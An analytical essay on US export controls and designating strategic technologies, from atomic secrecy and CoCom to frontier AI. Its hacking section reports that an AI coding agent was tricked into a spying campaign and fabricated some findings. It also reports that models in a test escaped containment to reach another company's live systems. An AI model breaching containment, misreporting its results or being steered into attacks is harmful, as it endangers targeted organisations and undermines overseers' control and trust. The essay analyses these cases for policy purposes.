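# Treating frontier AI as a security asset: lessons from earlier controls on strategic technologies

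## What it means to designate a technology, and how to tell whether it worked

Since the 1940s the United States has restricted exports of goods and knowledge that a rival could turn to military use. Civilian technologies that also matter to armies and intelligence services are a harder case than weapons, and officials in Washington have declared several of them critical to national security, including supercomputers, encryption software, satellite images and communications satellites. Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, date the system's main working aim to the 1970s: to stay at least one technological generation ahead of competitors and enemies in anything of military significance.

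Designating a technology means officially marking it as critical to national security, which brings restrictions on it. Officials who do this claim that the technology matters and that a rival could use it, and they limit who may have it. Either the claim or the limits can be wrong without the other, so judging a designation means assessing both.

### The legal instruments

Designating a weapon is a formal legal act. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President may "designate" items as defence articles, which places them on the United States Munitions List. The President has delegated this power to the Secretary of State under a regulation, *Designation of defense articles and defense services*. Anyone in the business of making a listed article must register with the government and pay a fee, even if they never sell abroad. Exports need a licence unless they are made by or for US agencies.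 A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Removing an item from the list takes longer than adding one, because the President must first notify Congress and wait 30 days.

Most civilian technology falls under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense* (2021). The act governs dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. (The legal definition also covers uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement.) Unlike earlier export statutes, which lapsed unless Congress renewed them, the act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Secretary of Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the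 licences. An export licence is government permission to send a listed item to a foreign country or person. BIS (2024) guidance to industry explains that whether a sale needs a licence depends on the combination of item, destination, end use and end user. The same machine may therefore need a licence for export to a rival but not to an ally.

The 2018 act also requires the President to run a standing process for identifying new technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". This is the closest dual-use law comes to designating a technology for the first time. Officials must take public comment and weigh how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development at home, and whether the control would limit its spread. Congress did not define "essential". Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, an economist's account of US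 policy from 2017 to 2020, points out that this left the executive branch to decide, and worries about the result: "If everything is about national security, nothing is about national security."

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. If a German engineer in a California laboratory opens a file of controlled design data, her employer has exported the data to Germany, and needs a licence if exports of that data to Germany require one. If she had since become a British citizen, the export would be to Britain, and if she held a US green card, there would be no export.

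Satellite imagery needed a different kind of control because the images are sensitive, while the satellite itself may never leave American hands. The Commerce Department therefore licenses the operator. Under the current federal rules, the eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the department classifies each satellite system by whether comparable images are already on the market. If foreign companies offer them, the license conditions are light. If only American licensees do, or nobody does, the operator must also obey orders to temporarily limit the collection or distribution of images when security concerns rise.

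The fastest instrument is the is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without a public rule. The legal basis is a provision of the 2018 act that lets officials notify people "individually by specific notice". Each letter sets out the items or activities it covers and how BIS will review applications, and BIS punishes a breach like any other export violation. A letter binds only the company that receives it, whereas the department's public blacklists, such as the Entity List, bind everyone who deals with the listed party. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that letters can cover items on no control list, and that chip companies received theirs in 2022 before the public rule of 7 October. The lawyer it cites complained that a company may get a letter while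 its competitor gets none. The department also acted against a single company in June 2026, when it ordered foreign nationals cut off from two AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the order, and Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department had lifted it by the end of the month.

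The government also has tools outside export law, some much blunter. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) describe the screening of foreign investment, secrecy orders on patent applications, and the "born secret" doctrine, under which information relevant to making nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists. They thought an AI version of that doctrine was very unlikely unless national security concerns rose substantially.

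### What there is to control in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, which regulators can count. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a spy would try to steal the weights first. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone may download these open-weight models. Others offer hosted access, where customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers.

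A government can order a developer to cut off a customer's access to a hosted model quickly, but it cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have already copied. Hosted access still raises a legal problem, because export law developed around shipments and technical data, and it isn't obvious what a developer has exported when a customer abroad types a question and gets an answer.

### Four verdicts

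People who argue about past controls usually argue about whether they "worked". Krige and Daniels warn that this question on its own oversimplifies the history. It helps to keep four verdicts apart:

- A designation is accurate if the technology did matter to security as claimed and a rival was able to use it.
- A restriction is effective if it denied or delayed the rival's use of the technology.
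- A restriction is overreaching if it covered people, goods or uses that did not carry the danger.
- A restriction is self-defeating if it left the state imposing it less secure than it would otherwise have been.

An invented case shows how a designation can be accurate while the restriction based on it fails. Suppose fishing fleets start using a new sonar buoy to find fish, and naval officers discover that twenty of the buoys in a line can also detect a submarine. A rival navy has the ships and engineers to use them this way, so the government designates the buoy and bans all exports. But a company in a third country makes a slightly worse buoy, and the rival buys that one, so it has a working submarine detector in year three instead of year two. With its new orders, the foreign company hires engineers, and by year six it makes the best buoy on the market. The home manufacturer has meanwhile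 lost two thirds of its customers, nearly all of them fishing fleets in friendly countries, and has cut its research. By the end of the decade the home navy is buying a worse buoy than its rival. The designation was accurate, but the restriction was effective for only a year, overreached from the start by banning sales to friendly countries, and was eventually self-defeating.

Different facts would change the assessment of the ban. If nobody else could have made the buoy, the ban would have kept it from the rival for good, but would still have overreached because of the fishing fleets. If the manufacturer had then gone bankrupt, and the home navy had also depended on it for torpedo parts, the ban might have been both effective and self-defeating. If the officers were wrong about submarines and the rival wanted the buoys for fishing, the ban could still have been effective in keeping the buoys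 from it, but the designation would have been inaccurate and the ban would have gained no security.

Bown allows for the same distinction. He accepts that a control aimed at a real threat can be the best policy available because it addresses the problem at its source, but he argues that a badly designed one can fail to address the threat while harming the economy and relations with other countries. He says only that American pressure on the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei may have backfired by leading Beijing to adopt a more aggressive industrial policy and search faster for other suppliers.

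Congress put similar standards in scattered parts of the 2018 act. Officials are to use controls only to the extent necessary, which limits overreach. They are also to keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership, which guards against controls that defeat their own purpose. Congress also declared that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. The act has other purposes too, including protecting human rights, and a control that denies nothing to anyone might still serve one of them. "Effective" in the sense above covers only denial and delay, so defending a control on other grounds requires a separate argument.

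### Three premises to check beforehand

The verdicts come after the event. A person deciding now needs something to check in advance, and the most useful short test comes from the controls on supercomputers. In 1993 President Clinton decided that the government should reassess those controls periodically, and the Commerce Department and the Defense Department released a study under that policy in 1998. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, open with three premises, all of which must hold if the controls are to be effective:

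1. There are problems of great importance to national security that people cannot solve without the technology, or can solve only in a severely degraded form.
2. There are countries of concern with the scientific and military means to pursue these or similar applications.
3. The technology has features that permit effective forms of control.

The framework extends one from an earlier study, *Building on the Basics* (1995). Both studies used it to examine where a licensing threshold might lie, but the premises do not depend on any particular threshold or on computers. Each premise can still be investigated if "high-performance computer" is replaced with "satellite image" or "frontier model", so the premises can serve as the general test for every technology discussed from here on.

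If the first or second premise fails, the designation is inaccurate. If the third fails, the restriction cannot be effective, even if the designation is accurate. None of the premises addresses overreach or the harm a control does to the side imposing it, so a control can satisfy all three and still be a mistake. The premises can also hold to different degrees. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that computer controls were still viable, although much weaker than in the past. They found many uses of interest to national security, but had difficulty finding any that strongly satisfied all three premises.

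The second premise is easy to assume but tedious to establish. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the executive branch had listed many military uses for high-performance computers in nuclear weapons, code-breaking, conventional weapons, and military operations. Except for nuclear weapons, it had not worked out how particular countries of concern might use the machines, or at what performance levels. The list described what a capable military could do with such computers, but a licensing officer needs to know what a particular buyer could do with a particular machine.

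### The world without the restriction

In the buoy story, the reader knows that the ban delayed the rival by one year only because the story gives both dates, year three with the ban and year two without it. In real cases, nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so every claim that a control worked or backfired rests on an estimate. Several kinds of evidence can support such an estimate, but none does so very well.

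Forecasts made before the restriction give the cleanest comparison. If analysts wrote down when the rival would have the technology and what it would do with it, others can later check the forecast against what happened. The gap that GAO found also matters here, because without a baseline for each country there is little to compare the outcome with.

The rival's behaviour is informative but hard to interpret. Smuggling, inflated prices and equipment kept in use past its normal life all suggest that a restriction hurts. So does a crash programme to build the technology at home, but such a programme can also make the restriction self-defeating, and it may take ten years to find out whether it has. Sales by suppliers in third countries are easier to interpret. If they rise to fill the gap, the restriction probably denied the rival little.

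Comparing a rival's progress in restricted and unrestricted technologies can mislead. Governments restrict what rivals most want, and rivals invest the most in those same technologies. A rival may therefore advance faster in restricted technologies even if every restriction slowed it down. Comparing domestic companies works better for measuring the costs of restrictions. Is-informed letters help somewhat here because they bind only the companies that receive them, so the sales of a competitor without a letter show roughly what the recipient's sales might have been.

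Opened archives and the testimony of the rival's engineers are often the best evidence of whether a designation worked, but they usually become available too late to help the people who have to decide.

The public record also tends to understate what controls achieve. Companies record lost sales in their accounts and publicise them, while a weapon that a rival failed to build leaves little trace outside classified files. Officials, however, can credit a control with preventing anything that didn't happen. Even the economic costs have been studied less than one might expect. In 2023, *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was still calling on Congress to fund a Commerce Department unit to examine the long-term economic effects of export controls.

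### The questions in order

The premises and the verdicts together give a decision-maker a set of questions. These are best asked in order, because a bad enough answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. What could a rival do with the technology that it could not do without it?
2. Who else can supply it, and how soon could the rival make its own?
3. Where should the threshold lie (the measured level above which the restriction applies), and who will move it as the technology improves?
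4. Should the restriction fall on machines, code, knowledge or access?
5. Would a limit on certain uses do the job of a ban on sales?
6. What does the restriction cost the country that imposes it?
7. Can outsiders check the rule, and can the government correct it and end it?

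## Establish what a rival could do with the technology

To make a checkable claim that a technology is strategic, an official has to name a military task the rival wants to perform, estimate how much worse the rival would do it without the technology, and find out whether the rival has the people, equipment and data to do it at all. These steps turn the first two premises of Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's supercomputer study into questions about one country. For example, "turbine blades are strategic" is too vague to be proved false, but a competent analyst could probably check within a few weeks whether certain blades would let a rival's transport planes reach a group of islands without refuelling, and whether its factories can already build the rest of the engine.

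### Atomic energy

What a rival could do with a technology has rarely been as obvious as it was after Hiroshima. "The significance of the atomic bomb for military purposes is evident," the U.S. Congress wrote in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though it added that nobody could yet tell how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. The Act moved control from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, it also continued the project's rigid controls on information and gave the protected information a legal name, Restricted Data. The "born secret" doctrine rests on that category. Congress also wrote that the controls should let enough information circulate to encourage scientific progress.

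Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts, made after the Japanese surrender, of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb without American secrets. They ranged from two years to twenty to never. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, many soldiers and politicians in the West thought the Soviets were technologically backward and expected them to need many years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which shocked almost everyone. The forecasters had to consider only one adversary and one technology, which the Americans already fully understood.

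Nuclear secrecy had failed before Congress wrote it into law. A US Energy Department history on OSTI, the department's archive of technical reports, dates the first Soviet intelligence about a British and American bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its bomb-building organisation. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who worked on the American project during the war, later passed its secrets to Moscow. In November 1950 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, estimated that this had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a news report of the time in the Papers Past archive. Dean was judging a foreign programme from the outside, but if he was about right, the United States would have kept its monopoly a year or two longer had Fuchs kept quiet. It is harder to say how much the Atomic Energy Act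 itself delayed the Soviets after 1946, since so much had already leaked.

Stolen information was also less useful without people who could apply it. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's work, describes how Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet research, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. He instead suggested the stolen ideas in seminars as promising lines of research, and his physicists did the work themselves. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test. Ord (2022), a study of the wartime bomb programmes, gives numerous examples of other nations that failed to meet the scientific, engineering or political requirements. A rival may therefore be unable to use a secret, but people who assumed this of the Soviet Union were wrong.

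Britain, an ally, also had the people to build a bomb. The British and Canadian governments had contributed technology and staff to the wartime project, but the new law cut off all allies from Restricted Data and caused a rift with London, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Britain built a bomb anyway and tested it in October 1952, and Congress reopened full cooperation in 1958. The designation was accurate, since the bomb mattered as claimed and a rival could build one. The secrecy may have worked against Moscow for a year or two, much less than its supporters hoped, and it overreached by covering an ally that nobody in Washington considered a danger.

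### Propellers for Soviet submarines

In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB ordered four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba. Each weighed about 220 tonnes and could move its cutting tool along nine axes at once, which is needed to shape a complicated propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the controllers and software. CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their export bans, prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore lied to the Japanese ministry, saying it was sending a simpler model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg falsely told the Norwegian authorities that its equipment was for that simpler machine. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also records a second order in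 1983, for four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines. The two orders brought Toshiba Machine about $28 million.

The scandal broke in 1987. By one account, an employee of the small trading firm that had arranged the contact tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause. Accusers said the machines had made the submarines twenty times quieter in a very short time, at a cost to the US Navy of between $1 billion and $100 billion. An estimate with a hundredfold range probably means that nobody has worked out what the technology changed.

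The military use was clear. Navies find submerged submarines at long range by listening for them, and a propeller gives off low-frequency tones as its blades turn. A machine with enough axes can cut swept-back blades that weaken those tones. How much difference this made depends on how quiet the submarines already were, and the best guide to that is a history of anti-submarine warfare published by the Federation of American Scientists. American naval engineers had been predicting a quiet Soviet submarine for twenty years. Some had staked their reputations on a class that went to sea in 1976 being quiet, but it turned out to be as loud as the rest. The Soviets then deployed the Victor III in 1978, and by 1981 the US Navy had realised how much it had underestimated the new submarine. Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's chief, later testified that Victor IIIs were "very hard to find".

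Toshiba Machine had installed only two of its machines by December 1983, so they can't explain why the Victor III was so quiet. In 1984 Watkins also said that the Navy still found these submarines by towing strings of low-frequency underwater microphones behind ships and submarines. These worked "every time" against the Victor III because they picked up the sound of its propeller. This implies that Soviet designers had already quietened the machinery inside the hull, probably by mounting it on vibration-absorbing rafts. The propeller was still loud, and the Soviets could use the Japanese machines to make quieter ones. By the mid-1980s they had combined both improvements in the Akula class, which came close to matching American submarines. One participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to keep contact with a single Akula.

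People at the time gave simpler explanations for the quieter Soviet submarines. Toshiba's lawyers reported that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a US government source countered that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". That doesn't fit the Victor III's dates. A letter to the newspaper, *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, asserted that Toshiba had sold such technology as early as 1974 and that the Soviets could have been using it by 1981. There are other possible explanations. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) reports that some naval circles called the Victor IIIs "Walker submarines", after John Walker, an American spy who sold secrets to Moscow for nearly twenty years. A Russian account reposted by IUSSCAA, an association of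 veterans of the US Navy's undersea listening network, points to more accurate gears and shafts as well as better propellers.

The sale was still dangerous. On the most likely reading, it gave the Soviet Navy a way to remove the last loud signature from submarines whose designers had dealt with most of the others. Congress heard a broader claim in 1987, but an analyst could have made this narrower one beforehand. Anyone who knew in the early 1980s that the propeller made the Victor III detectable could have predicted what a nine-axis machine would do for its builders. The Soviets also had the shipyards and designers to use it. They wanted such machines badly enough that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian investigators found a much wider trade in illegal technology than anyone had suspected.

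### Lists of critical technologies

While the Toshiba machines were on their way to Leningrad, the Defense Department was compiling the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was meant to tell export officials what to protect. Congress had asked for the list in 1979, and the department maintained it from 1980. Volunteer experts worked in groups, one for each of 20 fields such as aeronautics, biomedical technology and energy systems. At its longest, the list ran to more than 680 documents, according to the DoD Inspector General (2016).

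The entries in the US list of militarily critical technologies gave technical parameters, but it was hard to decide what the parameters were for. The law defined critical technologies by type, such as design know-how and key manufacturing equipment, without reference to what a given country could do with them. *Defense Technologies* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that working groups used their own interpretations of "militarily critical", and that some of the officials who had to approve the entries didn't know what the phrase meant. More than a third of those officials said they lacked the technical expertise for the job. A quarter never reviewed the updates, and the programme's managers counted a lack of response as approval. Nine of the 20 sections had gone ten years without an update. Licensing officials at the Defense and Commerce departments found the list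 too broad and too old to use, and in 1996 the Air Force had told its staff to stop using it.

According to GAO's follow-up, the Pentagon responded by doubling the list's budget to $4 million a year and promising to update every section every two years. But the updates stopped in 2011, and when GAO checked again in 2013, export officials still weren't using the list. In 2015 the Pentagon asked to be released from its legal duty to keep the list, but the Commerce Department opposed the request and the duty remained. Officials have since started another list, of programmes and technologies that preserve American advantages, but GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* reported that they had not decided how to tell other agencies what was on it.

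A broad list can be defended on the grounds that security and counterintelligence staff found the old one useful for deciding what to guard, and that nobody can foresee every military use of a young technology. The aim of staying a generation ahead, which Krige and Daniels trace through the history of American controls, doesn't depend on foreseeing any particular use. By the time an analyst can name the military task a technology would serve, a rival may already have it. But a list on which anything might belong doesn't solve this problem, because the officials applying it can't tell which entries to take seriously. A guess at the task, with a date for checking it, would at least give them something to revise.

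### What makes an asset strategic

The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, trace the failure of such lists partly to the lack of a theory. American agencies and panels published many of them in the late 1980s, when Japan looked like the coming technological power. One official panel of 13 people, which had the job of deciding what a critical technology was, never gave its criteria. Ding and Dafoe propose a formula instead:

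Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is an effect that falls on people other than those making the decision, so companies and individual military services won't take proper care of it on their own. Nationalization, or rivalry, is the extent to which the effect helps one country relative to another. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. An army can't do without machine guns, but almost any state can make or buy them, so there is no externality. Publications in basic science have large spillovers, but these reach everybody, including rivals. Aircraft engines score highly on all three factors.

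They describe three kinds of externality. In cumulative industries, such as aircraft engines, experience and scale make it very hard for newcomers to catch up. Industries that work like infrastructure, such as railways, improve many other activities, and the inventor can't collect all the gains. Dependency arises when a good has few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade then cut off Germany's supply.

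Machine tools are a good test of the scheme because American officials made the opposite mistake to CoCom's. In 1986, worried about dependence on Japan, they classed the whole industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports. Many of the tools were standard products that no single country dominated, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing this dependence. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have focused on a few types that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics. Meanwhile, military planners had overlooked rayon. In November 1988 Avtex, an American clothing-fibre company, announced it was closing, and the armed forces discovered that nobody else made the rayon for their missiles and rockets.

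The paper acknowledges that the formula can't be tested properly, because too many other things affect a country's wealth and power, and that its factors have no clear cutoffs. It also leaves open whether "strategic" should apply to a single invention, a class of techniques or an entire sector, which is the question the machine-tool officials got wrong. It adds that identifying a strategic asset doesn't justify any particular policy towards it.

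The formula is also hard to use for export controls, because it identifies what deserves a government's attention at the highest level but doesn't cover what a particular buyer would do with the technology. Various types of missile count as non-strategic because major powers can make or buy them, yet no sensible official would let a company ship them to a hostile state without a licence. The formula still requires someone to choose a value for importance, and two analysts who disagree about that value can each get the result they want unless they go back and name the task the technology would be used for.

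### Early possession and wide use

Ding later questioned whether keeping a technology from a rival matters as much as governments suppose. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarises his argument that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, and that dominating a few leading industries matters much less. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in most parts of an economy. German chemists made the celebrated discoveries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy. On this view, the outcome depends on how many ordinary engineers a country trains to use the technology.

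Ding and five reviewers debated his book in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can say beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose, and that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than any politician plans for. Ding answered that researchers can estimate a technology's breadth early, for instance by counting the patent classes that mention it, and that leaders can at least learn from his findings what to avoid. For example, he said, American policymakers are so focused on stopping AI innovations from leaking to China that they risk shutting out the Chinese students who add to America's own pool of engineers.

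David Kang doubted the Japanese case because Japan had far fewer people than the United States and was never likely to overtake it, whatever it did with computers, whereas China has four times the American population. Ding replied that by the early 1990s Japan's income per head was about 85 percent of the American level and its economy was 71 percent of the size of America's, compared with about 65 percent for China today. These figures support the claim that Japan was a serious challenger, but they do less to explain why its challenge failed. Kang blamed decades of avoided reform, which could account for much of the failure. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might break the pattern because it replaces workers quickly and can replicate itself, which is the most important question for AI.

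Even if Ding is right about economies, his argument does not cover some military uses, because a country that falls behind in productivity can still do great harm with a few copies of a technology. The Soviet Union needed only a handful of milling machines in one Leningrad plant, and it needed the design of a bomb only once. An official therefore has to decide which danger from frontier AI concerns her. If she fears that a rival's whole economy will pull ahead, keeping the best model from it for a year probably does little, and training engineers at home does more. If she fears one dangerous use that needs a single copy, Ding's history is no reason to worry less.

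### Frontier AI and hacking

The AI task people name most often is breaking into computer networks, and there are now measurements of how well models do it. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on tests in which models attacked a realistic simulation of a company's network. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. Over eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 for a full attempt. No public model finished it. The models did badly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once, and they were noisy enough for defenders to spot fairly easily.

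Those limits did not last long. In July 2026, British and American government testers published results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts, and a Chinese open-weight model did so in one out of ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers would get less help. The network was also weakly defended.

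There is evidence that a rival can use frontier AI for espionage. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent fabricated some of its findings, so the operators had to check them by hand.

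Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a serious change. Work that once needed teams of experienced hackers can now run continuously and in parallel for people with modest skills, and Anthropic has reported that a preview of a newer model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks the alarm is overblown. After the US order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models, he argued that hackers have used automated tools to find flaws for years and that at least four other countries are at or near the American level in hacking. He also argued that controls on missiles or chemical weapons are based on real examples of harm, while controls on AI are not.

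The last of those points is out of date. The espionage campaign was a real example, and so was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a supposedly isolated test found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski fairly blame that incident on bad containment, but the models still had to be capable of it. Lewis has a stronger point about the capable states. If they can already break into well-defended networks, a frontier model mostly adds speed. He cites estimates that one of the two models does in hours what other tools do in weeks. That could matter a great deal in a crisis, when defenders can't patch as fast as attackers find holes, but it doesn't mean that the rival couldn't break in without the model. The gain may be much larger for a smaller state or a criminal gang with few experts. Whether the danger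 is grave therefore depends on which rival the official has in mind, and the claim that "frontier AI is critical to security" doesn't specify one.

The simulated attacks also measure only how far a model gets on its own. She most needs a comparison of how far a trained hacking unit gets with the model and without it, so that she can say how much a restriction would take away.

### Frontier AI and biology

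Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the set. Because the assignment was random, the comparison group shows what people could do without the technology, whereas historians of the Soviet bomb can only guess at the equivalent.

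The result is evidence against the claim that the models of 2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far stronger. Because the trial tested novices, it applies mainly to lone attackers and small groups. A government with a weapons programme already employs experienced laboratory scientists, who might gain more from a model because they can tell good advice from bad, or less because they don't need the help. An official who wants to justify a designation by the risk of biological weapons would need the same trial repeated with current models and, if the rival is a state, with trained biologists.

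## Find out who else can supply it

Restricting a technology achieves little if a rival can get something comparable elsewhere, even when the rival has a use for the technology and the people to exploit it. Foreign availability is the extent to which a rival can do this, either by obtaining the item from someone else or by making it. The ban in the sonar-buoy story failed for this reason.

"Comparable" means good enough for the task that worries the official, which may be much worse than the best. After the United States cut Huawei off from 7-nanometre chips, the company built its 5G base stations with 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations older. An official who had asked only whether China could make the newest chips would have expected the ban to stop Huawei from building base stations.

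She needs to find out who makes a comparable item now, who could make one within the life of the restriction, and which allies would have to join. She can use catalogues and trade data to find current sellers. To identify who could start soon, she needs engineers who know how long a factory or a training run takes, and they may be badly wrong, as the forecasters of the Soviet bomb were. Allies matter most when they are the alternative suppliers. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* quotes Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, comparing controls without allies to "damming half the river".

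A rival that can't buy from the country imposing the restriction can buy from another country, smuggle, copy the item or develop its own. Each route calls for a different response. Only a new limit or an agreement with other suppliers will stop legal purchases, which include products designed to fall just under the limit. Customs officers and prosecutors can reduce smuggling, which usually works better for ten machines than for ten thousand. A rival that copies from stolen plans or a dismantled machine needs good engineers and gets the product late. An export ban can do little about independent development except withhold the tools those engineers need, and it may bring them more money and customers.

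### CoCom and the Soviet Union

For 45 years the United States and its allies tried to close all these routes to the Soviet Union through CoCom, the committee whose rules Toshiba Machine broke. They set it up in 1949, and it grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. A related committee, ChinCom, ran a stricter embargo against China after the Korean War began.

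Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of banned technologies, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any government could veto an addition to the lists or another government's sale of a listed item. If France wanted to sell a listed computer to Moscow, it had to ask the committee for an exception and argue that the computer no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user.

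But a veto could not make a government enforce the rules at home. Each government licensed and policed its own companies, and only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning sales by a foreign buyer to a third country. If a West German company sold a machine to a customer in a neutral country, the West German government had no say over where it went next.

The lists were often odd, and according to Galeev and Sastry they included typewriters in the early years. During the 1960s members settled on a narrower embargo of militarily significant goods, which worked reasonably well. Détente followed, and by the 1970s governments were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell Moscow machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Other members asked for more exceptions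 too, and some ignored the committee altogether.

Washington later took the opposite approach. An influential 1976 report to the Pentagon argued for controlling know-how more than products. It also favored controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that they would add to Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials pressed their allies to restrict personal computers. The Economist pointed out that anybody could buy them "at a thousand different places", so their foreign availability was very high.

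The Soviet Union also stole Western technology, so it didn't have to rely on exceptions. In 1963 the KGB created Directorate T to acquire this technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand agents around the world were assigned to steal it, some sixty of them near Silicon Valley. The agents placed people in Western companies, bribed customs officials and set up dummy firms. In 1982 John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union had.

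Governments mostly did little about the smuggling. Between 1977 and 1980 a network run by a man called Bruchhausen smuggled semiconductor equipment, and in 1983 smugglers diverted VAX computers, then among the most capable machines of their size. Both cases helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers, but Washington did not respond strongly to either. Only Toshiba's sale of the milling machines for submarine propellers was punished severely, and Galeev and Sastry suggest that this was partly because Americans were worried about Japanese competition. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment. The French government later explained that the French machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

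The allies also quarrelled because Presidents Carter and Reagan used export controls to punish Moscow for the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland. The allies had agreed only to deny Moscow military technology. Companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy because they couldn't tell which contracts would survive the next crisis. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and he gave up after five months.

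### Whether CoCom widened the Soviet lag

Nobody knows how far all this held back Soviet computing, and most of the estimates came from people with a stake in them. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a source inside Directorate T, code-named Farewell, to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. If Mountain and the department were describing the same lead, at least one of them was wrong. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet acquisition is the standard one, wrote that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

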